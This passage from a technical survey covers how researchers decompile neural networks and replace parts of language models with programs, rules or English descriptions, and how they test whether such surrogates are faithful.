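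A language model designed the strategy before encoding it in the weights, so a readable program existed from the start. Only about 4% of the weights are non-zero, and these have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000, which makes many units work like on/off switches. By contrast, in a Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are non-zero, with a median size of 0.08 and none above 9. Decompiling the language model's network is therefore more like decompiling Tracr's output than a trained network.

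Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games and gave Astra only the weights, without any tools. They asked what each network had been trained to do, which is easier than writing a program that reproduces its choices. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes in all three attempts and named the game. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, and it mistook the action that hits the mole for one the player avoids. In another game, it never identified that a spaceship fires the hazards the player has to dodge. In the third game, it worked out in only one of three attempts that the "up" and "down" actions fire shots.

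The layout is easy to recover. Each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and type of object, so a simple heatmap of the weights shows much the same thing. A surrogate for the network would have to specify when the network chooses each action. This also depends on the later layers, and the Whac-A-Mole example shows that Astra could get it wrong.

Language models may also fill gaps with guesses. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a Python session and the middle layers of three small language models, each with about 7 million weights. The models had been trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. In all 15 runs, Opus 5.5 correctly identified an attention head that copies earlier text, which it could verify by multiplying matrices. But when asked about the training language, it answered "English" every time. A decompiler's description of what a network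 is for therefore needs a separate test, even when its account of a particular component is correct.

### Missing probabilities

Most of these programs contain no probabilities, or only those from a softmax in the last line. MIPS and the Discrete Transformer produce programs that return definite values. Huang and colleagues trained their formal-language networks to mark each possible next symbol as allowed or forbidden. These networks don't define a distribution over strings, so KL divergence can't be measured.

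A program that ends in a softmax defines a distribution, but its only random choices are of output symbols. In the toy example, such a program would draw "cat" with probability 0.6 and then "runs" with probability 0.95, computing the grammatical number from the subject instead of drawing it first. This is a reasonable way to describe a transformer, which also makes no hidden random choices in a single pass.

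The larger problem is that the probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting match accuracy. In the program for the most frequent letter, the constant that multiplies the shares is about 10,000. For "obro", the scores of o and b therefore differ by about 1,667, and the program gives b a probability of e⁻¹⁶⁶⁷, which is effectively zero. If the network gave b a probability of 1%, it and the program would still agree on the top answer, but the KL divergence for this string would be about 16.6 nats. The pruning step does minimise KL divergence, but Huang and colleagues judge the final replacements by match accuracy.

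A program that reproduces only a network's most probable output omits the network's uncertainty. This omission is easy to overlook on tasks such as sorting or copying a list, because they have one correct answer and a well-trained network gives it nearly all the probability. A network that continues ordinary text spreads probability over several possible words at almost every step, so such a program would leave out most of its behaviour.

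One possible remedy is to keep the program's structure and fit the constant to the network's probabilities. If the network gave o a probability of about 0.99 for "obro", a constant of about 32 would reproduce it. The program's predictions would then be much less certain when the counts are close. For a string of 50 letters where one letter occurs 11 times and another 10 times, the program would make the first only 1.8 times as probable as the second. Anyone with access to the network could check this prediction with a few queries.

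## Replacing parts of a language model with programs, rules or descriptions

Researchers have so far decompiled only networks that have a few layers and perform one task. A pretrained language model has hundreds of attention heads and can continue any text, so researchers usually replace one kind of component and keep the rest of the network running. The replacement only has to reproduce that component's output, which the remaining layers still turn into next-word probabilities.

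One can test a surrogate by putting it in place of the component and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become. The baseline for comparison is zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero. A surrogate that does no better than zero ablation has captured nothing useful, even if it reads convincingly.

### Python programs for attention heads

An attention head assigns a weight to each available position, then copies information from the positions in proportion to their weights. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaces the weighting with Python code. Each program receives only the text and returns a table of weights with one row per token. The weights in each row add up to one, so the row is a probability distribution over positions. The head uses these weights to average over all the positions rather than sampling one at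 random.

The researchers worked with BERT-base and GPT-2 small, which have 144 attention heads each, TinyLlama with 704 heads and 1.1 billion parameters, and Llama-3B with 672 heads. They recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories, kept the largest 2.5%, and summarised them in a prompt. For one GPT-2 head, the summary of a sentence showed the words "He", "me" and "everywhere" each attending to themselves with a weight of at least 0.999. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function to reproduce the pattern, then saw the examples on which the function did best and worst and revised it once. The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head, and cost about $150.

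To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its weights Â with the head's weights A for every pair of positions:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Identical tables have an overlap of 1, and tables that never put weight on the same pair have an overlap of 0. As an example, take a head that reads "The cat runs" and a program that always attends to the first token:

| Current token | Head's weights | Program's weights | Sum of smaller weights | Sum of larger weights |
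|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| cat | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| runs | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The sums are 2.3 and 3.7, so the overlap is 62%. The first row always matches, because the first token can attend only to itself. A program that puts a share m of the total weight in the right places has an overlap of m / (2 − m), so an overlap of 69% means about 82% of the weight is in the right places.

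For each head, the researchers picked the program in the library with the highest overlap. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower means for what seems to be the same comparison, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, so the main figures may be somewhat too high. The programs fitted BERT much less well. Its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, which allows more complicated patterns.

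Hayes and colleagues then inserted the programs into the three models other than BERT, starting with the heads with the highest overlap. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the actual next tokens fell by about 14%. This was a fairly easy test because the test text came from the same collection of stories as the text used to produce the programs.

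The researchers ran two controls, replacing heads in the same order. In the first, each head received a program from a different category, for instance a syntactic program instead of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. The second control, zero ablation, did more damage than the programs at every level tested on GPT-2 and Llama-3B. On TinyLlama, the programs did no better than zero ablation until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

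Wrong programs are a weak control, because a program that makes a head copy strongly from arbitrary places will do a lot of harm if the head normally copies almost nothing. The categories also weren't clearly distinct, since all three models failed the researchers' own check that programs in different categories produce different patterns. Zero ablation is the more informative comparison, and the TinyLlama result suggests that many of the best-fitting heads do very little.

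### Heads that attend to the first token

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing to copy, and many heads then put most of their weight on the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the vector a head copies from this token is close to zero, so the weight contributes almost nothing to the output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) calls this an approximate no-op and describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the first token by default and becomes active only when the previous token is an apostrophe.

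A one-line program, "attend to the first token", would fit such a head very well. If one token in 50 follows an apostrophe and the head attends entirely elsewhere on those tokens, the program puts 98% of the weight in the right place and has an overlap of 96%, but it misses everything the head does. Its output is also nearly the same as that of zero ablation.

First-token programs are the best match for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. Replacement starts with the heads that fit best, so a figure such as "a quarter of the heads" can include many that contribute little to the network. Hayes and colleagues interpret the TinyLlama result this way. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that first-token heads are concentrated in highly redundant parts of the network, although removing the first token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it. The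 baselines for the overlap score spread attention evenly or pick a position at random, so they don't reveal this problem. A program that always picks the first token would be harder to beat.

The question-answering results have the same weakness. Accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks hardly fell when programs replaced up to 30–40% of the heads, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what these heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy, for up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs do something useful.

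### Programs borrowed from other heads

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program came from a prompt about a different head. In TinyLlama, the program generated from a head's own prompt had a mean overlap of 28%, compared with 67% for the best program in the library. One reason is that each head has only one program of its own, while the search includes hundreds of others. The language model was also given only a few sentences per head, and it sometimes added structure the head didn't have, such as a diagonal line of attention in a program for a BERT head.

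Borrowing programs improves the fit but weakens the explanation, because a general program that fits dozens of heads describes what they have in common, and a reader learns little about any particular head. In Llama-3B, a small set of programs recurs in nearly every layer. Hayes and colleagues think the library contains the right family of program for most of these heads but not the specific variants.

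The programs also set only the attention weights. Each head still multiplies every position's vector by its learned value matrix, then uses the program's weights to add up the results. Reading the program therefore shows where the head attends but not what information it passes on. In GPT-2 small, the programs for a quarter of the heads make about 3.5 million parameters unnecessary, less than 3% of the network's 124 million. The programs may also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical parser is itself a trained model, so some of the code is less transparent than it looks.

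### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to explain what an attention head outputs as well as where it attends. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the head's input vectors. They aimed to find rules that predict from the input features when each output feature is active. These rules depend on both sets of features, and a second training run might produce different features.

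The rules come from the head's weights. An output feature is active if the head's output points far enough in a certain direction, u. Each input vector is approximately a sum of active features, each with its own direction d. Multiplying out these sums, much as D-RASP does with symbols and positions, gives two kinds of score:

```
value score of k        = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u
attention score of q, k = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k
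```

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's learned query, key and value matrices. The value score measures how much the head increases the output feature by copying input feature k. The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to an earlier token with feature k. If both scores are high, they give a skip-gram rule of the form "k, then anything, then q". For example, one feature in the first layer has a value score of 0.139 for "If", and "then" attends to "If" with a score of 0.132. The rule is that the feature activates at "then" if "If" occurred earlier in the text.

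An absence rule arises when another word attracts attention without activating the feature. For example, one feature is normally active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The value score of "://" is 0.119, and its attention score with "com" is 0.079. The word "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com", 0.097, but a value score of −0.007, so it draws attention away from "://" without activating the feature.

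The size of the effect depends on how active the input features are. Suppose each has an activation of 10 and the head attends only to these two words. Without "twitter", the output feature receives 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter", multiplying by both activations gives attention scores of 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", so "twitter" gets e^1.8, or about six, times as much attention. The output feature then receives 0.14 × 1.19 − 0.86 × 0.07 = 0.11. If "://" occurred three times, it would receive 0.35. The result can therefore depend on how often each word appears, which makes this a counting rule. Friedman and colleagues found a few such cases in GPT-2, including a first-layer feature whose activation tends to rise when "games" appears several times.

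With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. The researchers keep the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by how much a small change in each attention score would affect the output feature on sample text. The final description joins the top-ranked rules with OR, so the output feature should be active if any of them applies.

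About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. Features there often depend on patterns longer than a pair of tokens, and the autoencoder's features may not be the right units for describing them. Hayes and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-2, where earlier layers were harder to fit, but they measured only where a head attends. A later head that attends mostly to the first token is easy to fit on that measure, even if the little it copies from other tokens is hard to predict.

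Absence rules were common. More than a quarter of first-layer features had a distractor, a word like "twitter", and the share was higher in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the feature was less active in them on average. To check that the distractor caused the difference, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of it to the start of passages, and found that activation was lower with more copies. They ran this test only on the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a known token.

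Such exceptions are hard to find by the usual method of reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Those passages contain many web addresses, but a reader can't tell from them that Twitter addresses are missing.

The test of the rules was lenient, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. For each feature, they used the passages that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random passages that didn't activate it. Random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate the feature, so the test hardly penalises rules that are too broad. For example, a feature might be active at one position in 1,000, and a rule might detect all of these positions but also wrongly detect 1% of the others. About 99% of the rule's detections would be correct in a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but only about 9% would be correct in ordinary text.

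The test also doesn't account for how active a feature is, and the researchers didn't put the rules back into GPT-2, so the rules' effect on its predictions is unknown. The 144 autoencoders have 294,912 features in total, and 100 rules per feature would make about 29 million rules. A person could check the rules for a few features but couldn't read all of them.

### A feedforward layer in plain English

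In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used English sentences as the surrogate for part of a language model. They first approximated the feedforward part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small model, with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few features active at a time. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active for each token.

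A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature after seeing passages that activate it. Another model, Llama 3 8B, then received a new passage with one description at a time and rated how strongly the passage's last token matched it. The researchers used these ratings as predicted feature activations, kept the 32 highest, and turned them into the layer's output using the transcoder's learned output directions. The descriptions therefore replaced only the first half of the transcoder. Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million ratings.

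The result was about as bad as zero ablation. The transcoder alone made Pythia's predictions as poor as those of an earlier version trained on a quarter of the data. With all the features simulated from their descriptions, the predictions matched those of a version trained on only 10–15% of the data. A simulator that ignored the descriptions and rated every feature as inactive would have done almost as well. When Paulo and Belrose simulated a random selection of features and kept the true values for the rest, the predictions were worse than when the selected features were set to zero. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder in the same layer also failed.

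### The false-alarm problem

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to descriptions that are too broad. In its account of the idea, EleutherAI, their research group, distinguishes sensitivity, the share of active features that the simulator rates as active, from specificity, the share of inactive features that it rates as inactive. Specificity is the harder requirement because 32,736 of the 32,768 features are inactive for any given token. A simulator that is right about 99% of the inactive features still wrongly rates about 327 of them as active, roughly ten times the 32 that really are.

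The table assumes that the simulator also finds all 32 active features, which is generous.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%. Keeping only the 32 highest ratings limits the number of errors but doesn't ensure that the right features are kept. For example, the description "legal terms" may be true of a feature that responds to one phrase in contracts, but it will also produce a high rating for every other legal term. Dozens of features may have similar descriptions.

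To reduce the false alarms, the researchers rescaled the ratings so that each feature was active about as often as in the transcoder. An average feature is active for about one token in 1,000, so rescaling sets nearly all ratings to zero, including many correct ones. Without rescaling, the network predicted text about as badly as if it had barely been trained, and rescaling only improved it to the level of zero ablation.

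Part of the remaining problem was the small sample. An average feature is active about ten times in 10,000 tokens, which is too few to estimate how to rescale its ratings. When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the ratings to the activations in the test passages, the rewritten network did beat zero ablation. A real surrogate wouldn't have those activations, but the result suggests that better calibration would recover some of the loss, and that the descriptions are more useful than the main comparison implies.

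### Stronger explainers

More recent methods produce narrower descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) discusses a feature that is most active on the word "forever". A public database of features describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method returns "forever". A simulator using the database's description would wrongly predict that the feature is active on every "eternal" or "permanent". *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one feature of Gemma 2 9B as "PHP code related to password hashing and verification using the bcrypt algorithm", which excludes even most PHP code.

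*SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that forms several hypotheses about a feature and tests them by running the model. Its instructions require at least one hypothesis about what should not activate the feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their own features, and a simulator sometimes predicted activations better from these descriptions than from the standard labels.

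Descriptions that score well on single features may still fail when they replace a whole layer. Paulo and Belrose scored each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. On 100 inactive passages, a specificity of 99% produces one false alarm on average, and a specificity of 99.9% produces 0.1, so the test can barely distinguish the two. Across a layer, though, false alarms outnumber the active features ten to one at 99% specificity and about equal them at 99.9%. Distinguishing these specificities reliably would take thousands of inactive passages for each feature, preferably including near misses.

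In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described activations in text instead of using a fixed list of features. They trained two language models together. One turns an activation vector into a few short passages, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. The training reward depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations at one layer, up from 30–40% at the start of joint training.

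These networks are far larger than Pythia 160M, but the task is easier in one respect. The first model reads the activation itself, while Paulo and Belrose had to predict the activations from the input text. The original network must therefore run up to that layer before the first model can produce the text, so a natural language autoencoder can't replace the layers whose computation it describes.

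The researchers used edited descriptions to change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned this. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the description, then added the resulting difference in activations to the network. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, which is closer to using a surrogate. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

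The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective permits this because the description only has to identify the activation. If the first model always wrote "Welsh kings" for passages about Korean kings, the second could learn to reconstruct the activation accurately from that wrong description.

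In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced such errors for Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model. During a short final phase of training, they rewarded claims that a language model could verify against the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But when they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive.

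Better reconstructions did not always mean more useful descriptions. After early gains, longer training made the descriptions less likely to reveal how the model was solving a maths problem or when a book excerpt was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The descriptions seem to fill up with whatever helps the second model most, which may not be what an auditor needs.

Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a natural language transcoder, which would explain the computation between one layer and a later one instead of describing a single activation. This would bring the method closer to replacing part of the network.

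### Choosing between code, rules and prose

| Surrogate | What it predicts | What it still needs from the network | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python program | where a head attends | the vectors that the head copies | one function call per head and text |
| Skip-gram rules | whether an attention feature is active | the input features, except in the first layer | about 100 checks per feature and token |
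| English descriptions of features | activations in a feedforward layer | the transcoder's output directions | 32,768 language-model ratings per token |

Code makes unambiguous predictions, so two people who run the same program on the same sentence get the same weights. If the weights are wrong, an engineer can find the line responsible. Code also takes little enough compute to test on millions of sentences, which makes rare failures easier to find. But it works best for patterns of words and positions. A Python function for sarcasm would have to call a classifier, which would hide the difficult part in another trained model.

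The rules are closer to the network's own computation, because every pair comes from its weights. They can be used to find an exception such as "twitter" without any example of it, and to design an experiment to confirm it. However, the rules are long, and above the first layer their terms are autoencoder features that still need names.

A sentence of prose can describe almost any concept, but it has no fixed meaning until a person or language model applies it. The same description can succeed with one simulator and fail with another, so a poor result may be due to the description or the simulator.

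*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a notation between code and prose for describing a model's features. The expression `[:symbol color:]` matches only the exact word "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches forms such as "colors", and `[:field color:]` matches words such as "red" and "blue". These parts can be combined, so `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a feature that responds to a politician's surname after a title. The expressions described features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B about as accurately as prose did. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard ways of generating prose descriptions.

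Only the `field` parts and descriptions of context need a language model's judgement, since ordinary code can check an exact word. Code can check a feature that responds only to "forever" with no false alarms (100% specificity) and very little compute. The language model's ratings, which take more compute, can be reserved for features that depend on meaning. In a layer like the one in Pythia, those ratings would still need an error rate below about 1 in 1,000 to keep false alarms from outnumbering the active features.

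## Measuring how faithful the program is

Researchers have scored surrogates by match accuracy, squared error, reward, overlap of attention weights and change in perplexity, and a surrogate can do well on one of these and badly on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that every explanation of a network is a surrogate that answers questions about it. Researchers should therefore declare which questions they ask and how often, which surrogates they allow, and how they score a wrong answer. The error of a surrogate e is its average score over the questions q:

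L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ]

In practice, a test can follow these steps:

1. Fix the input distribution. In the toy example, the program with independent draws always predicts "runs". It matches the network's top verb 60% of the time on the network's own sentences, but only 50% of the time if "cat" and "dogs" are equally common.
2. Choose a measure that suits the purpose before seeing any results.
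3. Set baselines, such as a surrogate that ignores context, zero ablation for a component, or the same analysis of a network with random weights.
4. Hold out data that played no part in extracting or selecting the surrogate.
5. Shift the distribution towards inputs on which the surrogate and its closest rivals disagree.
6. Intervene on the network's internals if the surrogate should describe how the network works as well as what it does.
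7. Report the surrogate's size beside its error. In Liu and Yang's audit of clinical models, for example, the more accurate surrogates were also about three times as long.

### How the measures disagree

The grammar with strict agreement always matches the toy network's top verb, but its KL divergence is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the 5% of sentences that contain agreement errors.

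The table also includes a third measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same set of outputs.

| Surrogate | Same top verb | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with number | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Strict agreement | 100% | infinite | 0.05 |
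| Strict agreement, with a random sentence once in 1,000 | 100% | 0.183 | 0.05 |
| Independent draws | 60% | 0.478 | 0.43 |

Strict agreement scores better than independent draws on match accuracy and total variation, but worse on KL divergence. The third row shows a common repair, in which the grammar occasionally picks one of the four sentences at random. If it does this once in a million sentences instead of once in 1,000, the divergence is 0.528 nats, which is again worse than independent draws. The divergence depends heavily on this probability, so researchers should report both.

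Match accuracy can also be low when the divergence is small. For example, if a network gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the surrogate reverses them, the match accuracy is zero but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

An auditor interested in rare outputs needs more than these averages. Suppose the network produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 runs and the surrogate predicts half that rate. This error adds only about 0.00002 nats to the divergence, so the auditor should compare the two probabilities for that output directly.

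Sampling can also hide an infinite divergence. The usual estimate is the average of ln(P/Q) over outputs sampled from the network. If the surrogate gives zero probability to an output that the network produces too rarely to appear in the sample, the estimate is still finite.

### How small errors add up

The KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If the divergence is 0.05 nats per token, the network assigns a token in its own texts a probability about 1.05 times as high as the surrogate does, on a geometric average. Over a text of 200 tokens, the divergence adds up to 10 nats, so the network assigns the whole text a probability about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as high, again on a geometric average.

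Match accuracy falls in a similar way. If the surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of tokens and the errors are independent, it matches all of a 100-token text with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real errors often cluster. If they all fall in a tenth of the texts, and the surrogate is wrong on one token in ten there, agreement per token is still 99% but about 90% of the texts match completely. Agreement per token doesn't determine how many whole texts match, so a report should give both. The 90% threshold for D-RASP programs applies to whole inputs, so an input with 50 independent answers requires about 99.8% agreement on each answer.

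These calculations give both models the same preceding text. If the surrogate generates text by itself, one word that differs from the network's choice can lead it into contexts that the network would rarely reach, as can also happen when imitating trained agents.

### Baselines, held-out data and shifted inputs

An error is hard to interpret without a baseline. Some of the SPiCe automata did worse than simple n-gram models, so they were poor surrogates whatever their scores. For a component of a language model, the essential baseline is zero ablation, as in the tests of programs for attention heads.

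Held-out data is easy to get, because anyone who can query the network can generate more. It matters most after a large search. Suppose a search tries 1,000 unrelated programs, each of which matches the network on 80% of all inputs, and scores them on the same 100 inputs. The best program will typically score about 92% by luck, but it would score about 80% on a fresh sample.

Held-out data from the same distribution cannot distinguish surrogates that differ only on inputs outside that distribution. In the toy example, only a new subject such as "cats" distinguishes the variables `singular` and `about_a_cat`. If the network treats "cats" as plural with its usual 5% error rate, the program with `about_a_cat` has a divergence of 2.65 nats on that subject. If "cats" makes up one input in 1,000, that divergence adds less than 0.003 nats to the overall average, so shifted inputs need a separate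 score.

### Whether the answers depend on the same inputs

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of tests to detect this. Its surrogates are open language models that stand in for closed ones, rather than programs. The paper compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, including some with 70 billion parameters, mainly on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark.

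Prediction fidelity compares the surrogate's log-odds of answering yes with the other model's. Attribution fidelity compares how much those log-odds change when the researchers delete part of the prompt. Both measures need only output probabilities. Mechanistic fidelity compares the models' internal responses to the same deletions. Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internals predict the other model's attributions.

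The score for most of these tests is r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other model's values. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

| BoolQ test | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Deleting sentences, correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
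| Deleting sentences, correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the agreement in predictions comes from separating yes from no. In the first two rows, models appear to agree much more on the answer than on what it depends on, but the gap nearly disappears within each group of questions. When both models are right, attribution fidelity is actually higher. For comparison, shuffling the sentence-level attributions gave a score of 0.175, and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913.

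Models with similar internals did not necessarily have similar attributions. The median r² between the open models' average attention patterns was 0.904, but these patterns explained only about 0.2% of the variation in attributions. Anyone who judged a surrogate by its attention patterns would have greatly overestimated its faithfulness.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence most influenced GPT-4o. On a third of the prompts, one sentence strongly supported its answer, according to Qwen. Qwen's predictions were right 82% of the time on these prompts, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% by chance. On the other prompts, Qwen's predictions were right 47% of the time.

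The same tests work for a distilled program. In the loan example, one could raise an applicant's age by a year and compare how much the program's and the network's log-odds change. A high r² is not enough to show that the program is faithful, because r² ignores scale. If the program's log-odds are always twice the network's, r² is 1, but the program gives a probability of 0.988 where the network gives 0.9.

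### Swapping parts of the computation

Changing the inputs still doesn't show whether the network computes its answers as the program does. For the toy network, an interchange intervention can test whether it uses grammatical number:

1. Run the network on "dogs" and record the activations that supposedly represent number.
2. Run it on "cat", but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
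3. Make the same change in the program by keeping the subject "cat" and setting `number` to plural. The program now predicts "run" with probability 0.95.
4. Check whether the network also predicts "run".

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. Like match accuracy, this score doesn't account for probabilities. A network that gave "run" a probability of 0.55 after the swap would count as agreeing with any program whose top output was "run", so for a probabilistic program it is better to compare the distributions as well.

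Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the basic requirement as

τ( Run(network after intervention i) ) = Run( program after intervention ω(i) )

where τ translates the network's state into values of the program's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the program. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the program. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), this equation alone does not show where the network represents each variable. That requires an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the network to each variable.

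The theory also doesn't specify which interventions to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Researchers have to choose and report them, as they do with the input distribution.

Single neurons rarely correspond to a program's variables. Geiger and colleagues discuss small networks that take two pairs of objects as input and output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural program for this task has one variable for each pair, which records whether its two objects are the same. Earlier work found no groups of neurons that behaved like these variables, but after rotating the coordinates of a layer's activations, it found groups of the new coordinates that did. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until swapping activations between inputs has the effects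 expected from the program.

### Mappings that fit almost any program

A search for a mapping can succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof's assumptions include that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

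A flexible mapping can do this by doing the computation itself. It can decode both inputs from the activations, compute the program's output after the swap, and write back an activation that makes the network produce that output. The network then passes the test even if it has no internal variable like the program's.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The hypothesised program has a variable for the order of the names. The flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex mapping fitted the program almost perfectly at every stage of training.

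The search did not succeed with every algorithm. For a small network that compares pairs, a program that copies the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of mapping. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the mapping was too small to use it.

Conflicting explanations can pass a faithfulness test even when the mapping is simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many subnetworks that performed the task without error, and several consistent interpretations of the same subnetwork. Two different algorithms also achieved perfect interchange accuracy, each at more than one location in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*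 adds that preferring the smallest faithful subnetwork doesn't resolve the conflict, because many incompatible subnetworks remain.

How much this matters depends on the surrogate's purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could require only that an explanation support prediction or control, in which case several may be acceptable. Someone who claims that the network uses a particular algorithm should either use a test that rules out the others or report every algorithm that passes.

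### Restricting the mapping

The most common reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which are too simple to perform most computations. In the experiments with Pythia, linear mappings became more accurate during training, roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively encouraging but have no formal reason to prefer linear mappings. Some networks store information non-linearly, so a test that allows only linear mappings could reject a correct program.

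Another reply is to judge a mapping by how well it generalises. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible mapping on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues accept even complicated mappings as showing that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. They cite work on a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Linear mappings helped predict whether the model would still judge correctly when the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. For a distilled program, this means training the mapping on one set of inputs and testing the swaps on a clearly different set.

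Linear mappings can also create false links, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines whether the verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). Both words are singular, and their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

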